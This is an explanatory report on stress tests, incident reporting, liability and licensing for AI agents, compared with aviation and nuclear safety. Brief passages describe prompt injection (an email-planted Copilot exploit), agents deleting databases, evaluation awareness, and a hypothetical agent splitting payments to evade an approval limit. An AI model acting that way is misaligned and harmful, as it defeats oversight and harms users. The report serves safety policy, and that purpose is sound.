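# Stress Tests, Incident Reporting, Liability and Licensing for High-Risk AI Agents: Lessons from Aviation and Nuclear Safety

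## AI agents and the four proposed safeguards

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or a bank account, with little human direction. Businesses use agents to write software, handle invoices and answer customers. A fault in an agent can do harm before anyone checks its output, and in 2026 several agents broke into real outside systems during security tests. Researchers and legislators have proposed four safeguards for the riskiest agents: stress tests before release, duties to report incidents, liability for harm, and licences. Aviation and nuclear power have used versions of all four for decades, which is why much of the debate about agents concerns how far those industries' experience applies to them.

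### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot and an agent can run on the same language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, but their output is used differently. A person reads a chatbot's answer and decides what to do. In an agent, code around the model, called the scaffolding, supplies a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, such as opening a page, running a command or sending a payment. The scaffolding carries out the request and feeds the result back as new text, and the model writes its next request. This loop runs until the model gives a final answer, a preset limit is reached, or a person stops it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, contrasts a plain language model that can draft a letter or recommend a stock with an agent that can send the letter and buy the stock.

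There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria. To be one of the 30 products it covers, a system had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into smaller ones, change things outside itself, and cope with vague instructions across different tasks. These criteria are closer to what people have in mind when they worry about high-risk agents.

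Developers partly choose how much freedom an agent has. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out a five-level scale, from a user who directs every step to a user who only watches, and treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. For example, the same model can be used in a product that pauses before every payment and in another that never pauses.

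The most capable agents run on frontier models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many applications. Laws need a measurable criterion, so they usually define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. But an agent also includes scaffolding, tools and permissions, and *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) objects that a threshold of computing power cannot account for these. It proposes sorting systems by their autonomy, their use of tools and where they operate. Under that approach, a modest model that can edit hospital records may deserve more attention than a powerful model that has no access to outside systems.

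Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually does harm through a person, such as someone who runs malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent with tools can attack a website directly. Stein adds that a model's faulty tendencies cause damage only if its tools allow it. An agent that can only read and reason might deceive its user, but agents with wider access have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

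Tools also bring in text from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot in which testers planted instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Another risk is that nearly all the products in the index run on models from just three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so one bad update could make many agents fail in the same way at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason.

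### How many people use agents, and how much freedom they give them

Agents have far fewer users than chatbots, but the number is growing fast. In early June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users for Codex, its agent for coding and office work. By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had passed 35 million, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The later count includes a second product, so comparing the two figures overstates the growth of Codex alone. The combined total is about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, passed four million users within weeks.

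People give these systems sizeable jobs. *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026) reported that, in a sample of individual Codex users, 70.2% had delegated at least one task that would take a skilled person more than an hour, and 25.6% had delegated at least one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, and the sample covered only users who let OpenAI train on their data. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than one user in ten runs three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

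The tools agents use are also changing. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use that went to tools for acting, rather than reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein inferred use from downloads, which do not show whether anyone ran the tool. Software work accounted for 90% of downloads.

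Anthropic's study provides the best evidence of how closely people supervise AI agents. The median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, although they also interrupted it more often.

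In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, which still amounts to roughly 8,000 actions. Human involvement was less common in harder tasks, at 67% for the most complex compared with 87% for the simplest. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built, so some actions may have had a human check at a later stage. The data are also close to a year old.

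Developers are among the heaviest users of their own AI agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that nearly all of OpenAI's staff use Codex, but warned that every figure came from the company. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the public can use it. A check made only at public release can therefore come after staff have connected a new model to the company's code and computers.

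### Hazard, near miss, incident, accident

Suppose a manufacturer gives an agent access to its payment system. The agent matches suppliers' invoices to orders and pays them, and it needs a clerk's approval only above €10,000. Such arrangements are no longer rare. *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary from the British government's AI Security Institute, counted 46 tool servers able to make payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later.

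A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm. Here, the hazard is that the agent reads emails from strangers and can also change suppliers' bank details. This has not caused any harm yet and may never do so.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, it would be a near miss if an AI agent followed instructions hidden in a forged invoice, replaced a supplier's bank details with a thief's, and scheduled a €9,000 payment, but a clerk happened to notice and cancelled it.

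An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or breaks a safety limit, such as when the money leaves the account while the clerk is at lunch. An accident is an incident with severe consequences. For example, the same fault could empty the account over a holiday weekend, leaving wages unpaid and putting a small supplier out of business.

These categories need clear boundaries because what must be reported depends on them. Ezell and colleagues use the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. An AI incident requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is anything that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", including near misses and ongoing dangers. If the agent splits a genuine €40,000 bill into five payments of €8,000, and so gets round the approval limit,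 the supplier still receives exactly what the manufacturer owes and nobody loses money. Unless the event breached a legal duty, it is at most a hazard under the OECD definitions. Under a definition that includes broken safety limits, it is an incident, and arguably a more worrying one than the €9,000 theft, since no outsider tricked the agent into it.

### The four safeguards

A *stress test* puts a system under harsher conditions than normal use to find where it fails. The developer usually runs it, sometimes with an outside evaluator or a government institute, before release and again after major changes. Testers would connect the payment agent to a dummy ledger, send it forged invoices, hidden instructions and contradictory orders from two managers, and make the approval service stop responding. If the agent fails, the developer can repair it, restrict its permissions or hold it back before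 it handles real money. A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 products they studied disclosed no internal safety results, and only four products came with a safety document about the agent itself.

After something has gone wrong, the developer or the business that deployed the agent sends an *incident report* to a public authority or a shared database, within a deadline if the law sets one. California already requires frontier developers to report what its statute classes as critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have enacted similar duties, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main purpose of reporting is to learn from incidents. Bommasani and colleagues argue that authorities need to know what happens after release because even perfectly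 designed safety policies will let some serious harms through. They also argue that reports can expose gaps in regulators' existing powers.

For agents, a useful report has to contain more than the outcome. Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools. In the manufacturer's case, the logs could show whether the model misread the invoice, whether it followed hidden text, or whether the scaffolding never passed on the approval limit. Each fault has a different remedy. Some schemes add a safe harbour, a legal promise that a party who reports promptly will be spared some penalty or liability.

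*Liability* is legal responsibility for harm, usually a duty to pay. The injured party starts the process, and a court or a settlement fixes the sum, which an insurer may cover. The manufacturer could seek payment from the model's developer or from the firm that built the payment product around the model. Either might answer that the manufacturer had set the approval limit too high. Under a negligence rule, the manufacturer must prove that the other side was careless. Under strict liability, the party that the law names must pay for the harm regardless of care. Liability is meant to compensate victims and to give whoever can prevent the harm a financial reason to do so. With agents, it is often unclear who can prevent the harm. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents as joint products of a platform and its customer, neither of whom can fully see or control the other's part.

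A *licence* is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The developer applies and supplies evidence, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The authority can grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it, and can withdraw it later. A licence could be required to train or release a very large model, or to operate an agent in a sensitive setting such as payments, where one condition might be that a person approves any payment above a certain sum. Licensing requires the developer to satisfy the authority before anyone is exposed to the system.

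The safeguards fall at different points in the life of a model, though several come into play more than once.

| Stage | What happens | Which safeguards can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model | A licence to train, in the strictest schemes; early tests |
| Internal deployment | Staff use the model inside the company | Stress tests before wider access; reports of internal incidents |
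| Release | Customers gain access | Final stress tests; a licence to release or operate |
| Use | Customers add tools and permissions | Reports of near misses and incidents; fresh tests after updates; checks on licence conditions |
| After an accident | Investigators look for causes and victims seek payment | Incident report; liability claims; suspension or withdrawal of the licence |

Liability is in the last row because claims arise at that stage, but it is meant to influence developers much earlier, when a developer that expects to pay for accidents decides how much to spend on avoiding them.

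### Why aviation and nuclear power are the usual models

Accidents in both industries are rare but can be catastrophic. An airline or reactor operator that waited for accidents to learn from would learn slowly and only after great harm, so both industries collect reports of smaller failures. Ezell and colleagues borrow directly from this practice. Their framework for agents follows the same logic as a scheme that aviation investigators use to trace a pilot's error back through cockpit conditions and supervision to the organisation's decisions. For an agent, investigators might trace a mistaken payment back to a hostile email, and from there to how the developer trained the model.

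Outsiders also cannot judge the technology for themselves. A manufacturer that rents an agent cannot inspect the model inside it, just as a passenger cannot inspect a turbine blade. In aviation and nuclear power, public regulators with technical staff inspect the technology on the public's behalf. They approve designs and operators, receive reports and can order a halt. People who want similar authorities for AI can therefore point to working institutions, and both supporters and sceptics can examine decades of their records.

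### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody has run a controlled trial of a licensing regime for AI agents, and agents have not been in wide use long enough to produce good accident statistics. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count historical cases, modelling and simulation, as well as observed harms, as evidence for AI policy. The records of aviation and nuclear power can show what certification, reporting and licensing achieved in practice, and where they failed. Calculations can show the most that a run of clean tests can prove about a rare failure. Experiments on agents can reveal particular faults and measure how often they occur under the conditions the testers chose.

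Case reports from 2026 can show how a failure unfolded, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate without a count of the uneventful runs. Comparing the same events with the reporting statutes shows which ones the law would have covered. Licensing bills, and the steps governments have already taken to hold back models, suggest how an authority might use a licensing power and on what information. Economic theory predicts how liability changes a developer's spending on safety, and the nuclear industry's special insurance rules offer a real case to compare with the prediction. Comparative studies address the underlying question of whether lessons from reactors and airliners still hold for software that its maker can copy a million times and alter overnight.

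## The aviation record: certification, confidential reporting and independent investigation

Civil aviation relies on checks before an aircraft carries passengers, reports of what nearly goes wrong in service, and independent investigation of accidents. In the United States, a different body leads each task. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and airlines, NASA runs the best-known confidential reporting system, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Much of this arrangement grew out of particular crashes.

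### Approving a design, a factory and an aircraft

A manufacturer needs separate approvals for a design, for the factory that builds it and for each finished aircraft. The authority issues a *type certificate* for the design once the applicant has shown that it meets all the applicable requirements. The textbook *Airworthiness* points out that this certificate does not allow anyone to fly.

A *production certificate* allows the manufacturer to build copies of the approved design. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency first audits the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer can then obtain an *airworthiness certificate*, which lets an individual aircraft fly, for each copy without proving the design again.

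The FAA's *How it Works* divides the certification process into seven phases, starting with a briefing on the proposed aircraft. The agency reviews the design and the methods the company will use to show that the design complies. Ground and flight tests follow, along with a review of the maintenance the aircraft will need. The FAA says certification takes five to nine years for an entirely new type of aircraft.

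Designs stay in production for decades, so much certification work concerns changes to existing designs. The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* explains that a major change needs its own approval, through either an amended or a supplemental type certificate. The original manufacturer normally seeks an amended certificate, which typically takes three to five years. Other firms, such as one that converts airliners into freighters, seek a supplemental certificate. Parts that the change does not affect can often remain under the older rules that applied when the design was first approved, which makes updating an old aircraft more attractive than designing a new one.

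The FAA's certification service has just over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists for nearly all US civil aircraft products. They cannot check everything themselves, so federal law lets the agency delegate work to an Organization Designation Authorization, a company unit whose members carry out inspections and approvals on the FAA's behalf. These members are paid by the company whose work they check, though the FAA insists that it has never let companies certify themselves. Delegation dates to the 1920s, and Congress has pushed for more of it in recent decades.

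Some certification tests are literal stress tests. Engineers calculate the limit load, the greatest load they expect a structure to meet in service. The structure must then carry 1.5 times that load for three seconds without failing. In February 2006 Airbus bent the wing of a test A380 until it broke, slightly short of 1.5 times the limit load, and had to strengthen the wing.

For an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats, the manufacturer must also show that everyone can leave within 90 seconds, in darkness and through no more than half of the exits. The rules set minimum shares of women and of people over 50 among the volunteers, and require bags and blankets in the aisles. In the A380's test, 873 people got out in 78 seconds, though without smoke or any real danger that might have caused panic.

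Bird-strike tests show how a fixed test can become less realistic over time. Engines and airframes must undergo tests with birds of 1.1 to 3.6 kg, depending on the part and the aircraft, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). The populations of all nine frequently struck species that weigh 3.6 kg or more have grown.

### One failure in a billion hours

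Physical tests cannot cover every combination of faults in an aircraft's wiring, hydraulics and computers. For these systems, regulators set a maximum failure rate that depends on how much harm a failure would do.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
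| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The billion-hour figure comes from a rough calculation, which European guidance on the rule sets out. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave an allowance of one in ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

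10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The drafters admitted that the figure of one hundred was arbitrary. The target also applies to each catastrophic failure separately and does not cover accidents that begin with a tired pilot or a storm, so an aircraft that meets it will still crash more often than once in a billion hours.

Nobody could fly a prototype for long enough to observe such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose two independent computers each fail about once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. If both draw power from the same cable, however, a single break can disable them together, and multiplying the two rates is no longer valid. Regulators therefore also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

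This method does not suit software well, because software does not wear out and there is no accepted way to calculate how often a design mistake will cause trouble. Engineers instead classify each function by the harm its failure could do, and the more serious classes require more review and testing. This approach depends heavily on classifying functions correctly, which engineers failed to do with the Boeing 737 MAX.

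### Reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, came down too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

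The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975 but soon realised that pilots would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA to act as a third party, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

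Anyone involved in aviation can send a report, online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can alert whoever can fix it, without naming the reporter. They group reports of the same event, choose some for fuller analysis, and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, sends back the top strip of the form as proof of submission, and destroys the original. The de-identified account goes into a public database.

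The strip matters because a prompt report can spare its author a penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation by some other route, it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

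The protection is limited, because the FAA can still put a finding of violation on the person's record. A separate regulation bars the agency from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

In its first years ASRS received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month, and the total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by then, roughly one for every 280 reports. Many alerts concern small problems. One in 2023 was about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, and the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross. ASRS has no power to order such changes.

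About 42% of reports have nothing to do with a broken rule, according to AOPA, so people do not file only to protect themselves. But the reports are a poor measure of how often things go wrong. The FAA cautions that many incidents go unreported, and that even senior pilots' estimates of how far they dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. Reporting also depends on the kind of mistake. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 reports by European pilots, found that lessons were especially scarce for incidents that began with poor decisions.

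Pilots' trust in their employer also seems to affect whether they report safety information. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compared surveys of European and Australian pilots. About 84% of the Europeans trusted their airline to have a "just culture", in which an employer punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes, compared with 57% of the Australians. Fewer Europeans admitted to having withheld or played down safety information (33%, compared with 53% of the Australians). The two groups worked for different airlines under different laws, so trust may not explain the whole gap.

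The same design has failed on American railways. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a confidential railway reporting system that was also run by NASA and modelled on ASRS. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. ASRS had an advantage because the FAA involved airlines and unions early in its design.

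### Investigation without blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets the international rules for accident investigation. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country of its operator, may each send a representative. Investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and Annex 13 expressly excludes assigning blame or liability.

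Aviation investigators start with more evidence than investigators in most industries. The flight data recorder stores at least 25 hours of measurements, such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. A second recorder captures speech and other sounds in the cockpit. Both have casings that can survive a crash and fire, so investigators can often reconstruct events without relying on survivors.

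The NTSB has a small staff and relies on what it calls the party system. It invites the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and others with technical knowledge to join the investigation, and the FAA takes part by law. It excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants. The parties help establish the facts, but the Board alone decides the probable cause. The system has an obvious weakness, because a manufacturer helps investigate its own product while it may expect lawsuits over the same crash, but nobody else knows the product as well.

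US law tries to keep accident investigations separate from lawsuits. Neither side in a claim for damages may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence. Victims can still sue and use the investigators' factual reports, but they have to prove fault themselves. The Board may publish transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the recordings. These limits give people somewhat less reason to stay silent when investigators question them.

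The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to the recommendations it receives, but it may refuse them. Wei and Heim argue that the NTSB's lack of regulatory power makes investigations more collaborative, because companies that take part gain information without facing a regulator. Proposals for an AI investigation board often take the NTSB as their model.

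In January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The accident shows both what the NTSB can do and what the reporting systems had missed. Within two months, the NTSB had judged that the airspace design posed an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations. The NTSB reports that the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. But investigators had found the danger partly in existing data, which nobody with the authority to move the helicopter route had acted on. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport had passed within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically more than 15,000 times. In 85 cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

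Many countries also fail to finish their investigations. According to the magazine Airways, final reports had appeared for only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and for about 41% of the fatal ones. Some of the more recent investigations may need more time, but other airlines cannot learn from a report until it is published.

### Evidence from accident rates and bird strikes

Flying has become far safer while these institutions have developed. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates the worldwide risk of death at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a fall of about 97%.

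The causes of the improvement in safety are much harder to identify. Jet engines became more reliable, airlines fitted alarms that warn crews of approaching ground, and pilots began to practise emergencies in realistic simulators. These changes reached most of the world's airlines at around the same time as better reporting and investigation, so no comparable group of airlines had only one of them. Economic conditions are another complication. Stamolampros, in *Economic pressures on airlines’ safety performance*, found that fuel prices, stock market volatility and other economic conditions were strongly associated with accidents and incidents at US airlines.

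The causes also overlap. NASA credits ASRS with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars idle talk during critical phases of flight, and to the origins of collision-warning equipment. If those measures saved lives, reporting deserves an unknown share of the credit. NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

Annual accident figures are too erratic to settle whether a safety reform has worked. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recorded 1.58 accidents per million flights in 2020 and 1.01 in 2021, and noted that a single accident can distort the rate. Twelve fatal airliner accidents in 2025 killed more than 400 people on board. If the underlying risk stayed the same and accidents happened independently, chance alone would make a yearly count of twelve vary between about five and nineteen. A reform that cut the risk by a fifth could therefore go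 unnoticed for years.

Collisions with birds and other animals are common enough to provide better statistics. American pilots, airlines and airports report them to an FAA database, mostly voluntarily. Wei and Heim report that Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife biologist who has studied the database since the 1990s, estimated that 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft reached it. Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015) cites a much lower figure from Dolbeer's work of the same year, 47% of strikes between 2009 and 2013, up from 42% in the previous five years. The two figures probably cover different sets of strikes, so the 91% should not be applied to wildlife strikes in general.

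AIN (2015) reported that Dolbeer considered mandatory reporting unnecessary because the FAA already received enough reports to follow national trends. A voluntary system can be useful even if it is incomplete, but readers of its totals have to separate changes in danger from changes in reporting. The FAA's figures per 100,000 take-offs and landings show how far the two can diverge.

| | 2000 | 2024 | Change |
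|---|---|---|---|
| Airports certificated for airline service: reported strikes | 12.70 | 41.29 | 3.3-fold |
| The same airports: strikes with damage | 1.40 | 1.46 | +4% |
| General aviation airports: reported strikes | 0.79 | 3.02 | 3.8-fold |
| The same airports: strikes with damage | 0.26 | 0.46 | +77% |

At the larger airports, reported strikes more than tripled while damaging ones barely changed, probably mainly because people now report strikes by small birds that they once ignored. The average weight of the birds in the reports fell by 64% over the same period. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, likewise attributes the rise in its incident reports since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. A rise in reports can therefore be a good sign.

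It is harder to tell whether the reports made flying safer. The FAA thinks that wildlife management, which uses the database to identify the most dangerous species, probably kept damaging strikes stable near larger airports even as populations of big birds grew. It notes that damaging strikes increased above 1,500 feet, where measures on the ground have no effect. The comparison is reasonable, but smaller airports also saw no significant increase below 1,500 feet, even though the certification rule that requires wildlife plans does not apply to them. Something other than those plans may have kept damaging strikes from rising near the ground.

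### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX, an update of an airliner first approved in 1967. The FAA treated the MAX as a change to the previous model and issued an amended type certificate in March 2017. The new engines were larger and sat higher and further forward, and when the nose was already high they tended to push it higher. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose back down.

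MCAS was originally meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when sensors indicated both a high nose angle and high acceleration, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single sensor on the outside of the nose could then trigger it repeatedly.

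Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor failure, which in a real cockpit also sets off a stall warning and several other alerts. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

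The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, including work on MCAS. FAA engineers and pilots tested the system in flight but lacked complete information about it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement. In a January 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about what the system could do.

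On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely, but their notes for the mechanics did not mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the motor. As with TWA 514, one crew had survived the problem and the next did not learn enough from it.

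The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The NTSB concluded that a bird had probably broken off the sensor's vane, while Ethiopia's investigators, who led the inquiry under Annex 13, blamed an electrical defect. In both accounts, MCAS put the aircraft into a fatal dive because a single sensor was faulty.

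The MAX had been in service for 22 months, with fewer than 400 aircraft by the end. Even if all of them had flown day and night from the start, they would have logged only about six million hours. Two crashes from one kind of failure in that time is a rate more than 300 times the target of one per billion hours, and the true ratio must be much higher. Boeing had not assessed it against that target because it had not classed the failure as catastrophic.

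The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after other countries had done so. The aircraft stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. The revised MCAS software compares readings from two sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilot.

Official reviews disagreed about how much was wrong with certification itself. A team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA had known too little about it. The House committee went further in 2020, blaming faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and grossly inadequate oversight by the FAA. However, a special committee of the Department of Transportation found in January 2020 that the certification system was sound, and that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would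 not necessarily have made it safer. The last point is somewhat persuasive, because a longer process would have helped little if nobody had challenged the same assumptions about pilots.

Congress mostly sided with the critics. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that act without a pilot's command. It requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work, and bars the agency from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. Congress also had the FAA create a confidential reporting programme for its own safety staff. *FAA Implements Internal Voluntary Reporting System* (Lynch, 2021) traces the programme to the MAX crashes. In 2022 the agency began requiring companies to investigate any allegation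 that managers had interfered with employees doing the FAA's work, and to report the results.

The Act also set up a panel of 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel delivered 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. A month earlier, a plug filling an unused doorway had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. This time the fault was in production, not design. The factory had a production certificate but missed the error, and the FAA itself had issued the aircraft's airworthiness certificate. The agency had taken that task back from Boeing for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and returned part of it in September 2025.

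## The nuclear record: licensing, risk analysis, event reports and post-Fukushima stress tests

American power reactors had run for a combined total of almost 4,000 years by the end of 2025, according to Balch's *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026), a law firm's summary. The world's jet airliners together log that much flying time in less than a year. Because its record is so short, the nuclear industry relies more than aviation does on written safety arguments, risk calculations, reports of small faults and inspections by other operators.

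### How an American reactor gets its licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every nuclear plant individually. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the original two-step route. A company first applies for a construction permit and submits a safety analysis report covering the design, the site and the ways the plant could fail. NRC staff check the report against the regulations and examine the emergency plans and the company's competence. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives its own opinion, and the law requires a hearing before the NRC grants the permit. Once the design is final, the company applies for an operating licence, and the staff and the committee review the plant again.

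Each step gave opponents a chance to bring a legal challenge, as Lochbaum (2014) noted in *Nuclear Licensing*. A company could also finish a plant but never sell power from it commercially. This happened with the roughly $6 billion Shoreham plant on Long Island, largely because local authorities refused to take part in its evacuation plan.

Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction. The licence lists the inspections and tests the company must carry out and the results required. The NRC lets the plant start only after verifying that the company has done this, and opponents can then contest only whether the plant meets the licence's criteria. An application can also rely on a site or standard design that the NRC has already approved. Even so, 98% of operating US plants were licensed through the two-step route, according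 to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*.

Much of the review concerns *design-basis accidents*, the accidents a plant must be able to withstand. One example is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, combined with a loss of grid power and the failure of one safety component. The company must show by calculation that, in this case, the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below about 1,200°C. The choice of accidents also determines which equipment must meet the strictest standards, so omitting an accident can leave a plant without the protection it needs.

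The licence limits what the operator may do once the plant is running. For example, it may require a shutdown if a safety pump is out of service for more than a few days. The operator needs a licence amendment to change such limits, and must check whether other changes need approval too. NRC resident inspectors work at the plant full time. A typical reactor receives 2,018 hours of routine inspection a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

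The NRC can also order a shutdown. It closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. But it has sometimes hesitated. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers soon found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

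### The safety case

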